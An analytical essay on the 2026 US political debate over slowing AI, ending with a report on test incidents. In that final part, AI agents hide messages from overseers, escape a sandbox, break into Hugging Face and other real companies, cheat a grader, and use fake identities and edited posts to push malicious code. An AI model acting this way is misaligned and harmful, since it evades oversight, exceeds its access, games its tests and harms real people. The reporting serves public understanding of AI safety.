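According to *黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026), Huang told Klein that there was no scientific basis for putting the chance of doom at 10%. He has a point, since nobody derived a figure like Hubinger's from a record of past cases or a tested model, neither of which exists. Andreessen complained in 2023 that the people making such predictions had no testable hypothesis and couldn't say what would prove them wrong. Huang also cites Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 statement that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do better. Huang says AI has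 instead increased the demand for radiologists. Hinton's mistake is a good reason not to defer to him about extinction, though it doesn't show that he is wrong about it.

None of this supports Huang's claim that the risk is 0%. If nobody can estimate the risk scientifically, nobody can show scientifically that it is zero. Huang's earlier remark, that apocalyptic predictions were not grounded in science, is much easier to defend. Dina (2026) observes in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that the earlier remark was about evidence, whereas "0%" is about probability.

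Even if Huang is right about 2030, he could be wrong about whether companies should slow down now. Many people who want a slowdown would agree that the world will probably still be here then. Hubinger's estimate runs well into the 2030s, and the danger Amodei describes for the coming year is a hijacked internet and enormous economic damage.

This is the weakest of the four arguments if the risk is large. The argument is that nobody has demonstrated the danger, so nobody should act as though it were established. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much warning there would be before a real catastrophe.

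### Leadership as national power

Sacks has compared trying to stop technology to "ordering the tides to stop". He said that since it will come anyway, "we might as well be the leader". In *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, Smith (2026) calls this technological determinism and finds it throughout the administration's policy.

In August Sacks applied the argument to Amodei's proposals for regulation, saying that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI". DMVs are the state offices that issue driving licences, and they are known for long waits. In Fortune's account of his argument, AI models would queue for testing and approval while China would not adopt the same constraints. Trump made the argument more simply in September, writing "Whoever wins AI, WINS" and adding that he wouldn't stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution or the internet.

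A person could accept Hubinger's 10% and still find this argument convincing. If another country is going to build dangerous AI whatever America does, American restraint may not reduce the danger much, and it would leave the United States weaker when the danger arrived. This makes the argument the most robust of the four, provided that the rival really intends to keep going and the winner can control the AI it builds.

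Slogans about winning the AI race tend to leave out the condition that the winner must keep control of what it builds. A country that builds superintelligence first and then loses control of it has gained no power. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of a two-player race in which the harm from losing control can exceed the value of winning. To say that whoever wins AI wins everything is to assume the largest possible prize, which in the model leaves the least room for an agreement to slow down.

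Sacks's tide metaphor is also odd because he worries that a testing agency would hold up American companies, and no agency can hold up a tide. He would presumably answer that American rules slow down America but not the rest of the world. That is reasonable, but it changes his claim from one about technology to one about what China would do.

Huang praises speed but only partly shares this argument. He thinks American technology should benefit America first, but he objects to bans on selling it to China and told CBS that every chip company should "compete for the world". He also wanted to talk to Xi Jinping about global standards for AI.

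### Do the companies want relief from the law?

Huang accuses the people calling for a slowdown of wanting something other than safety. He claimed they were not asking for more laws. "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do ..." he said in an interview quoted in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026). He told Klein that he meant antitrust law and product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause.

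He is right about antitrust. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes Amodei's request for a waiver that would let competing companies discuss joint limits on the pace of development. The legal obstacle was real. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause, and by late September companies that backed pacing were facing an antitrust lawsuit. But not everyone calling for a slowdown wanted a waiver, and Altman said OpenAI could begin without one.

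An antitrust waiver also deserves suspicion, because agreements between competitors to hold back usually hurt customers, which is why they are illegal. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that a waiver would create a cartel that protects Anthropic from smaller rivals. A waiver limited to safety and overseen by a regulator would be less objectionable than a general one.

Huang's charge about product liability does not fit Amodei. The passages thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* show that Amodei's proposed law would leave existing liability in place. Amodei published the proposal two months after Huang spoke, so Huang could not have read it, but the waiver Amodei had requested in September was for antitrust. Some other company may have asked for more, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said AI firms had sought liability shields, though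 he didn't say which firms, according to CNA's *AI firms should not get regulatory waivers, Nvidia CEO says on podcast*.

Amodei wrote in his September essay that regulation covering every American frontier company would be "the most effective method of pacing", so the claim that they were not asking for more laws is wrong.

Huang's proposal to apply existing law first is stronger than his accusation. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a 2025 proposal by a former government official, explains why. Federal law has long protected internet platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. AI companies have not traditionally had that protection, so courts can already hold them responsible under common law. *Be It Enacted* would still go beyond existing law by requiring frontier developers to disclose how they evaluate and reduce serious risks.

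Liability works well for harms that a court can put right, but it is much weaker against catastrophe because a company cannot pay out more than it has. If an accident would do ten trillion dollars of damage and the company responsible is worth one trillion, it could be made to pay for at most a tenth of the harm, and after an extinction there would be nobody to sue. The claim that existing law is enough therefore depends on the possible damage being limited. Amodei wants both liability and regulation.

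### Trump from September to November

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay, Trump wrote a series of posts calling fears about AI a hoax. He asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The same day, he telephoned Huang, who was on stage at the All-In Summit, a conference run by the podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and repeated the claim. Huang did not adopt the word "hoax".

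Trump argued that month that AI needed no new restraint because existing criminal and civil law could deal with any problems. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG and SMART" president, as Financial Express reported. On 19 September he announced an "AI Force", modelled on the Space Force, and an AI "czar" to be named later. By the end of the month he had signed a voluntary accord with the leading companies.

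In early November Trump sounded more open to limits on AI, saying "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

He had therefore moved from denying the danger to saying that it needed management, which makes it easier for Republicans to support safety measures without contradicting him. His policy changed less. He had talked to Xi about guardrails in May and issued an order on AI in June, so the November remarks partly returned him to his position before the "hoax" posts. Throughout, he put the lead over China first and preferred arrangements that depend on his own authority or the companies' consent over rules that would bind the companies. In November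 he might have accepted a voluntary test or a White House task force as a guardrail, but probably not a regulator who could stop a company from training a model.

### How far the opponents of a slowdown agree

Huang and Trump both reject a slowdown, but Huang calls safety concerns legitimate. He would also close a laboratory that could not contain its models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the danger is made up.

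Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg's view is closer to Huang's. He argued in September that every AI company has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, partly because it would be liable if something went wrong. He thought a larger network of independent evaluators might help but did not endorse giving them the deeper access that Anthropic wants them to have, according to Xataka's *Jensen Huang, CEO de Nvidia*.

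Amazon refuses to choose between progress and safety. It says companies should release models only when they are ready, after rigorous testing and with strong safeguards, and it expects the industry to work out the right protections "in partnership with government". That leaves more room for public rules than Huang's first statement at Dreamforce did. But almost everyone would like both progress and safety, and the dispute is about what a company should do when its safety work falls behind. Amazon's answer covers the release of a model but not the months in which the company trains and uses it internally.

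Microsoft barely belongs in this camp. Xataka counts Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among the backers of Amodei's call, although he most clearly supported independent evaluators. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, said that regulation "is not a nasty, dangerous word" and denied that the warnings were alarmist or self-interested.

In October Nadella argued that companies should treat an advanced model as they would a powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. A company could adopt this limit on how it operates AI without slowing the training of its next model, so people who want speed and people who want a slowdown could both support it. But a stop control is only useful if a person notices in time that something has gone wrong and the model can't get around the control.

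## Critics of the AI industry on the left and the right

Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both spoke on 15 September at the Pro-Human Assembly, a one-day conference at a Washington hotel. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, organised it to push Congress to act on AI. Attendees included clergy, Hollywood actors and parents of children who had died by suicide after talking to chatbots, according to WKNO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) also lists two national union leaders and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a conservative Republican from Tennessee, as scheduled speakers.

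The alliance had begun six months earlier, in March, when Bannon joined progressives, unions and faith groups in a declaration of principles, as AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported. Only seven of the 33 principles in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) come under the heading "Keeping Humans in Charge". Most of the others concern monopolies, children, privacy and the legal responsibility of companies, so a person who doubts that AI could kill everyone might still agree with most of the document. Its endorsers include Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader.

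### What Sanders and Bannon want

| | Sanders | Bannon |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | An immediate pause on advanced AI until a federal regulator has rules and a review process | A slower pace, but no halt to American development |
| Superintelligence | A permanent ban | Endorsed the declaration, which would prohibit it until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it |
| Regulator | A new cabinet-level agency | A national body, possibly like the Atomic Energy Commission |
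| China | A treaty between Trump and Xi | No American chips, technology or training for China |

In *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, from his Senate office, Sanders said that a driver racing towards a cliff doesn't "just ease up on the gas pedal". He seemed to have Amodei's idea of pacing in mind. Greg Casar, who co-sponsored the legislation, is a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus.

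Under their bill, a person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means the state dissolves it. The new agency would monitor frontier models from development onwards. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to resist shutdown.

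In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that developers could easily modify to do so. That is a much lower bar than exceeding people at nearly everything. A strict regulator might decide that models already on sale meet this definition and are therefore banned, while a lenient one might wait for a system that no human could rival. The bill's alternative test is whether a system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is closer to what people fear but very hard to measure safely.

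Bannon's proposal is vaguer. In an interview for NPR's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026), he asked for immediate executive action while Congress worked on a longer-term law. He suspects that the companies asking for rules want a "moat" against competitors and a way to shift their financial risks onto the public. He mentioned the Atomic Energy Commission as a possible model, but Congress had given that agency the job of both promoting and regulating nuclear power, and abolished it in the 1970s largely because the two jobs conflicted.

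Sanders and Bannon disagree most about China. Both are trying to answer the usual objection to a pause, made by House Speaker Mike Johnson, that China would overtake the United States. Sanders favors an agreement with China, and points out that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev reached a nuclear arms deal despite their ideologies. Bannon wants to cut off what the United States supplies to China. "We give them everything," he told NPR, arguing that after a cutoff Washington could "take our time" over regulation.

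Each plan rests on a belief about China that could be wrong. Sanders assumes that Xi would sign a treaty and keep to it, while Bannon assumes that Chinese AI would stall without American technology. Bannon also wants to expel Chinese nationals who work for American AI companies, which could send China some of the talent it has been losing. NPR cites a Carnegie Endowment study of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American companies or universities in 2019. Years later, 87 were still at American institutions.

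Their policies overlap more than their speeches did. Sanders and Casar also want export controls, and Casar argued that American safeguards would slow Chinese models because those models benefit from American technology. But in May Sanders had called for American and Chinese scientists to share technical information and agree on "redlines" for dangerous behaviour, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reports that Bannon wants to "quarantine every aspect" of AI from the Chinese Communist Party. It is hard to see how the scientific exchanges could take place under such a quarantine. When Bannon told the Assembly that the United States should stop training Chinese technology students, there was "a rather awkward silence in the room", according to The New Republic's *What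 Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*.

### The populist and religious right

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, makes a more detailed conservative case against the industry than Bannon does. *The American Covenant's Answer to AI* (Hawley, 2026) begins with the Puritans, who crossed the Atlantic in 1630 and swore to live as free people under God's laws. Hawley contrasts their idea of liberty with the freedom of the strong to do as they please. He says Americans have repeatedly chosen "to put people before money", though many in his party believe that free markets built American prosperity. His example is the Homestead Act of 1862, through which Lincoln offered settlers 160 acres of public land.

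If Hawley is right about that history, regulating AI continues an American tradition, and conservatives need not apologise for it. He thinks the decision belongs to citizens. The Lion's *Sen. Hawley* quotes him as writing, "A country governed by experts is not a republic." It also reports that he wants to stop chatbots from sending sexual material to children or encouraging them to kill themselves, and to make companies that build data centres get residents' approval and supply their own electricity and water.

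Religious conservatives also have a deeper objection, about what people are for. WORLD's *A fundamental split among Trump supporters* contrasts social conservatives, who take their bearings from human nature, with libertarians in the technology industry who hope to transcend it. In the religious view, human dignity comes from God and doesn't depend on superior intelligence, and work and family matter as parts of a good life as well as for income and security. A superintelligence that obeyed every instruction and made everybody rich could still be a disaster if it left people with nothing worthwhile to do. Amodei fears that building powerful AI will go wrong, but some of these critics would also be unhappy if it succeeded.

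Religious leaders have warned about catastrophe too. Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on protecting the human person in the age of AI, and in July the Vatican hosted Nobel laureates who signed a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, according to Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026).

Tucker Carlson, the former Fox News host, has brought the extinction argument to a populist audience. Three days after Jacob Coxon's resignation thread, he released a nearly two-hour interview with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the transcript in Secondo Piano News' *Perché l'IA è pericolosa?* (2026), Carlson asked why anyone would want to build a machine smarter than people, and Soares answered that many of the builders sincerely hope to cure cancer and ageing.

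At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He wants companies to be liable for harm done by AI agents they designed recklessly, and users to be liable if they deploy agents recklessly. He also wants prosecutors to be able to charge a company that knew its agents could commit crimes and failed to take reasonable precautions.

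Recklessness is usually harder to prove than carelessness, because the person responsible must have known about the risk and ignored it. But AI companies have published warnings about their own models for years, and a prosecutor could cite those warnings as evidence that they knew. Hawley's plan might therefore discourage companies from writing down their concerns, unless the law also required them to report those concerns.

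### Three conservative camps

Hawley's views put him among the sceptics, one of three groups that The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* distinguishes. The sceptics are mostly religious or populist, and they worry about jobs, children, local communities and the concentration of power in a small elite. Bannon calls what they fear "technofeudalism", in which rich technology companies rule over everyone else. The group also includes establishment Republicans such as Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah. DeSantis has directed state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on protecting families from AI, according to a summary on the aggregator PulseAugur.

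The techno-optimists are roughly the tech right of David Sacks and Marc Andreessen, and they want Congress to stop states from making their own AI rules. They are the smallest group, but they have money, energy and people in senior government posts.

Most elected Republicans belong to neither group. They generally favour business and oppose regulation, and haven't thought much about AI. The magazine includes Senator Ted Cruz of Texas among them, as someone who has tried to balance the competing interests. Senator Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania seems to be another, judging by *America and the AI Revolution*, a speech published in City Journal in which he says he is sceptical of both "doomers" and utopians. He recalled a carpet mill that employed 2,000 people in his home town before globalisation, and said that people who lived through its decline have good reason to fear AI. But he also described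 an "existential race" with China that America must not lose.

Republicans in this middle group usually side with the techno-optimists, except when a concession is small. Many will ask data centres to pay more for their electricity but won't restrict construction. The House bill that leaders scheduled for the week of the Assembly, which aimed to shield households from the energy costs of data centres, was one such concession. To get anything more ambitious through a Republican Congress, the sceptics would have to persuade many people who have so far preferred small concessions.

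Some issues divide people within the same camp. Sacks and Jensen Huang favour selling advanced chips to China, while policy institutes that otherwise like AI oppose it. Officials have used the phrase "winning the race" for opposite policies, so it doesn't settle the question. Leicht notes in *Three Fault Lines in Conservative AI Policy* that many on the right saw Joe Biden's limits on chip exports as a way of winning the race, and that Sacks later used the same language when he withdrew them.

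In The American Conservative's *The Left Is Right About AI*, a senior editor concedes that Ezra Klein is right to worry about unreliable AI agents, and says this puts him at odds with the magazine's executive director. The editor thinks many conservatives have turned against warnings about AI because of who is giving them.

### The left's case: jobs and ownership

In a speech in the Congressional Record, Sanders quoted Amodei's description of AI as "a general labor substitute for humans" and OpenAI's aim of building systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. He allowed that the AI companies might be exaggerating, but he thought Americans should listen to them.

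An example shows why he moves from jobs to ownership. Suppose a company takes in $100 million a year, pays $60 million in wages and leaves $40 million for its owners. AI then takes over half the work at a tenth of the cost. The wage bill falls to $30 million, the AI costs $3 million and the owners keep $67 million. The company produces as much as before, but its total wages have halved, and most of that money now goes to the owners. Competition might force the company to cut its prices, which would pass some of the gain to customers. Even so, if AI can do most work, people who live on wages will have less bargaining power, and income will depend much more on what people own.

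Sanders wants the public to own part of the industry. The New Republic describes his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act as a way to distribute AI companies' wealth and give the public a role in managing them. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York have also proposed a moratorium on new data centres. Shapero's *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* reports that Sanders asked at a press conference with union leaders how anyone could "throw millions of people out on the street" without a plan.

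The size of the threat to jobs is very uncertain. Sanders cites forecasts that automation could displace nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade, according to TheBlaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, whose conservative author shares his alarm. That would be more than half of all U.S. jobs. McCormick says early evidence suggests otherwise, because the companies investing most in AI are hiring. This evidence is weak, since a company that adopts AI may grow by taking business from rivals that then lay people off. But there have been no job losses so far on the scale Sanders describes.

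Sanders's fund is also in tension with his pause. If millions of Americans received money from AI companies, they would have a financial reason to want those companies to grow, and so would the government that held the shares. A regulator who stopped a dangerous model would cut the public's income. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest. Sanders could reduce the problem by keeping the regulator independent of the fund.

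Sanders blames both catastrophic risk and inequality on a few very rich people making the decisions. This helps explain why, after building his career on wages and health care, he sponsored a ban on superintelligence. Some Democrats share parts of his view. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts has wanted to break up the largest technology companies since long before ChatGPT. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* notes that she and Bannon have ended up on the same side of an AI bill. In November 2025, responding to Anthropic's report of a largely automated cyberattack, Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut wrote that AI was going to "destroy us" unless regulating it became a national priority.

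### Democrats who disagree or keep quiet

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, called the data centre moratorium "idiocy" and said it would give China an advantage, according to Political Bytes' *Bernie Sanders plans to schmooze with top Beijing AI experts* (2026). His point was reasonable, because stopping construction in the United States would slow American companies while Chinese companies could carry on. American companies could, however, build some of the same capacity abroad.

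Other Democrats prefer to work with Republicans on modest measures. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington signalled in the spring that she was open to the White House's framework for AI. At the Assembly, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts presented a bill she had written with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and called for "a long sequence of small correct decisions". Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC, had praised the pair's bipartisanship without endorsing the bill. Trahan's approach may take too long if Hubinger's estimate of the danger is anywhere near right, but if the danger is smaller or further off, it has the advantage that Congress might pass something.

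Some Democrats have avoided the subject. Casar admitted at the Assembly that he had "at points held back, for fear of sounding alarmist", and said that the time for that had passed. As late as the spring, Responsible Statecraft described Sanders as the only prominent politician calling for serious international cooperation on the risk.

### Present harms first

Sanders has also annoyed people the left might have expected him to listen to. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con* and host the podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, devoted an episode to a panel he had held on the existential threat of AI. They described the panel as part of "Bernie's descent into doomerism".

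Their complaint comes from the AI ethics movement, whose best-known figure is Timnit Gebru. She co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, when she left after a dispute over a paper she had written with Bender and others about the problems of large language models. Critics like Gebru point to biased hiring software, mass surveillance, facial recognition that repeats the biases in its training data, and employers who use AI to exploit workers, as Texas Public Radio explains.

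On this view, talk of extinction distracts people from these harms and advertises the product, since a machine that might end the world must be very powerful. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that some people regard doomerism as another form of hype. Such talk may also help companies avoid blame. If a company can say that its AI went rogue, people may stop asking who built it and who let it run. Hawley said much the same at his hearing, when he objected to companies that warn about the end of the world but won't accept responsibility.

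The point about blame is good whatever the size of the risk. The accusation of hype explains less, because although it might account for what a chief executive says before selling shares to the public, it doesn't fit Coxon, who left before his Anthropic shares vested. A warning can also be true even if it is good advertising.

The division between present and future harm has also become less clear. In 2023, Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* contrasted people worried about far-future risks that sounded like science fiction with people worried about the chatbots and deepfakes of the day. The attack on Hugging Face fits neither description very well, because it has already happened and is also an early, fairly harmless example of what people who fear loss of control expect.

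### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the extinction framing for a different reason. They think AI will change the world about as much as electricity or the internet did, and over a similar length of time. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) presents this view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat it.

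Their main argument is that putting a technology to use takes longer than inventing it. A laboratory may produce a capable model in months, but companies then have to build reliable products, and workers, managers and regulators have to change how they do things. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their factories around them. Adoption is slower still in medicine and other fields where mistakes can kill people. On this view, society has time to notice problems and adapt.

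The word "normal" misleads some readers. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* points out that Narayanan expects AI to automate large parts of many occupations. He and Kapoor also don't necessarily deny that superintelligence is possible. According to dkalish in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, they reject a "fast takeoff", in which it arrives within a few years. The same article describes a debate between Kapoor and Eli Lifland, who wants a pause as soon as possible. They agreed that AI as general as human intelligence wouldn't appear overnight, but differed greatly on when it would.

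Narayanan and Kapoor favour a policy of resilience, which means strengthening the defences and institutions that would limit the damage from misuse or accidents. They think drastic measures to stop superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, because they would concentrate it in a few hands. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their work, accepts much of what they write about reliability and slow adoption, but accuses them of using it to play down how much AI will change the world.

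Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will be adopted slowly is strongest for hospitals, schools and ordinary companies. Amodei himself admits that the industry hasn't yet delivered on its big promises, as they would have predicted. The argument is much weaker for recursive self-improvement, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as it has trained it. Slow adoption also offers little protection against attacks, because a model can attack a hospital's network even if the hospital hasn't installed it. Narayanan and Kapoor can still reply that real-world bottlenecks, such as the time experiments take, will slow research inside the laboratories too.

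### Remedies for both kinds of harm

People who put present harms first and people who fear extinction could want many of the same laws. The declaration addresses both concerns. Its endorsers want companies to test chatbots before release, as they would a drug, for their effect on suicidal thoughts. They also want independent reviewers to examine highly autonomous systems before anyone builds them. Developers would be liable for defects and inadequate safety controls, regardless of how many people were harmed. Executives could face criminal charges over products that exploit children or cause a catastrophe.

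A government that built an agency to test chatbots would have inspectors, legal powers and experience that it could later use on more dangerous systems. The declaration's endorsers show that the idea appeals to both sides. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a longtime critic of surveillance by technology companies, signed it, as did Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works.

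But the remedies only partly overlap. Testing before release can catch a chatbot that encourages self-harm, but it comes too late to prevent a failure during development, like the Hugging Face break-in. A pause on frontier training would not help someone wrongly rejected for a job by an existing program. Campaigners and legislators also have limited time, so they must choose which problem to address first.

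### What the coalition can block, and what it can't build

The populist critics have found it easiest to unite against proposals, since they can oppose the same one for quite different reasons. Many of them opposed a moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected in 2025 by 99 votes to 1. They also dislike bailouts, liability shields and rules written by the companies.

This habit of blocking could hinder a slowdown. Amodei wants antitrust waivers so that companies can agree to go more slowly. Hawley answered such proposals with "no, no, no", and Bannon suspects that the companies want protection from competitors. Both men have reason to be suspicious. But if they stop the companies from coordinating, and the companies are right that none of them can slow down alone, only the government could slow the industry, and Congress would have to agree on a law.

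Critics on the left and right haven't agreed on a remedy. Sanders wants scientists to develop the safety rules and a powerful federal agency to enforce them, whereas Hawley distrusts government by experts and would rather rely on courts and prosecutors. They would also disagree about what to do if AI replaced most workers. A share of the profits would do much to solve the problem as Sanders describes it, but it would not satisfy a conservative who thinks people need work for its own sake. The American Conservative concedes that the sceptics on the right have no clear vision of what they would build instead.

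Liability is probably the most promising issue for critics on the left and right to work on together. Hawley's plan needs no treaty with China and no new agency, and a senator can vote for it without deciding whether AI might cause extinction. Left-wing groups already like some of his work. When he opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, the consumer group Public Citizen welcomed it as an important step but "only a start", according to Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* (2026). People who fear extinction would also see a liability law as just a start, because a court can act only after the harm has happened.

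## Whether the incidents of 2026 support fears of losing control

In 2026 several AI companies admitted that their models had broken into other people's systems during testing. The best-known cases all happened in cybersecurity tests, in which testers ask an AI agent to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data called a flag. (An agent is a model that works through many steps by itself, using tools such as a web browser.) Testers usually switch off the filters that stop a released model from hacking, to find out the most the model can do.

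### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 very hard hacking tasks, on several models, including one that it never intended to release. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

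The agents could use an internal service for installing software. During training in May, agents had begun leaving notes for each other on this service and had found a way to reach the internet through it. Their activity overloaded the service on 4 July. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the notes, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were online again.

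The agents went looking for answers to the test. One found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed, and shared them. Others used the credentials to get into the company's servers, where they hoped to find the answers. They ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents took about 17,600 recorded actions between 9 and 13 July and reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any software it shipped.

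Much of this hacking, which took days, did nothing for their scores. Most of the agents already had the right flag because they had cheated, but they had read online that the grader also checked how they found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this.

The agents didn't all behave alike. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others read the message board, wrote that the activity was unethical and took no part.

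Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, the same day agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and announced its involvement on 21 July. Sources told Reuters that OpenAI did not know what had happened until after the attack was over, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

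### Gemini and three real companies

In May Irregular, a firm that tests models for several AI developers, asked Google's Gemini to retrieve information from a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. Irregular had left internet access on by mistake. Gemini guessed passwords until it got into one protected system, and in two other cases it found login details in a public repository and used them, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026).

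Each time, the model stopped once it recognised that the company was real. It reportedly took no information. Irregular told the AI companies in late July, about two months later, and Google informed the three businesses and the federal authorities. Google confirmed the incidents publicly only on 18 September, after questions from *The Wall Street Journal*. According to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, Google had chosen not to publish because there was no damage, and compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers report security weaknesses to the organisations affected. That comparison is favourable to Google, because companies that run bug bounties invite researchers to test their systems.

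Irregular confirmed that the same security problems had led to incidents with other companies' models. Anthropic has described four incidents with its own models, all in tests that one outside partner had built and misconfigured. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one. It then searched roughly 481 million and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Claude did much of the reviewing, so the result depends partly on how well Claude recognises its own misbehaviour.

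### Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests frontier models before their public release. In July it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions from ten of those runs that went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 (3%). The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

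In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. The activity began on 25 July. Security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and stopped everything within about an hour.

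Unlike the agents at OpenAI, Mythos 5 did not escape. AISI had deliberately given it internet access so it could download tools, and had not told it to leave strangers alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led it to conclude that no legitimate solution existed. But it misbehaved in other runs where it had the instructions it needed.

A kinder explanation is that Mythos 5 took the whole thing for a simulation. Anthropic and AISI both investigated this and published their results in October. When Anthropic restarted the model from a particular point in the original run, it began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. When AISI edited the model's summary of its work so far to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, the attack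 rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. It often concluded on invalid grounds that the targets were simulated. This happened to be true in the replays, which were simulations, but the model had reasoned the same way in July, when the targets were real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to count bad behaviour as evidence of an alignment failure even if the model wrote that nobody involved was real.

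### Three readings

Paul Christiano sees the incidents as early signs of something much worse. He helped invent the standard method of training models on human feedback, led safety work at the US government's AI centre until this year and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Penalising them sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, and that a swarm of agents could try to overthrow a government as early as next year.

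OpenAI's investigation gives him some support. During a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, agents became more likely to probe systems they were not supposed to access and to pass data to each other without permission. The training also rewarded some of the probing. However, Christiano notes that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely. Those are large gaps in the evidence. Agents pursuing test answers may do a lot of damage, but it takes a further argument to conclude that they would try to seize control.

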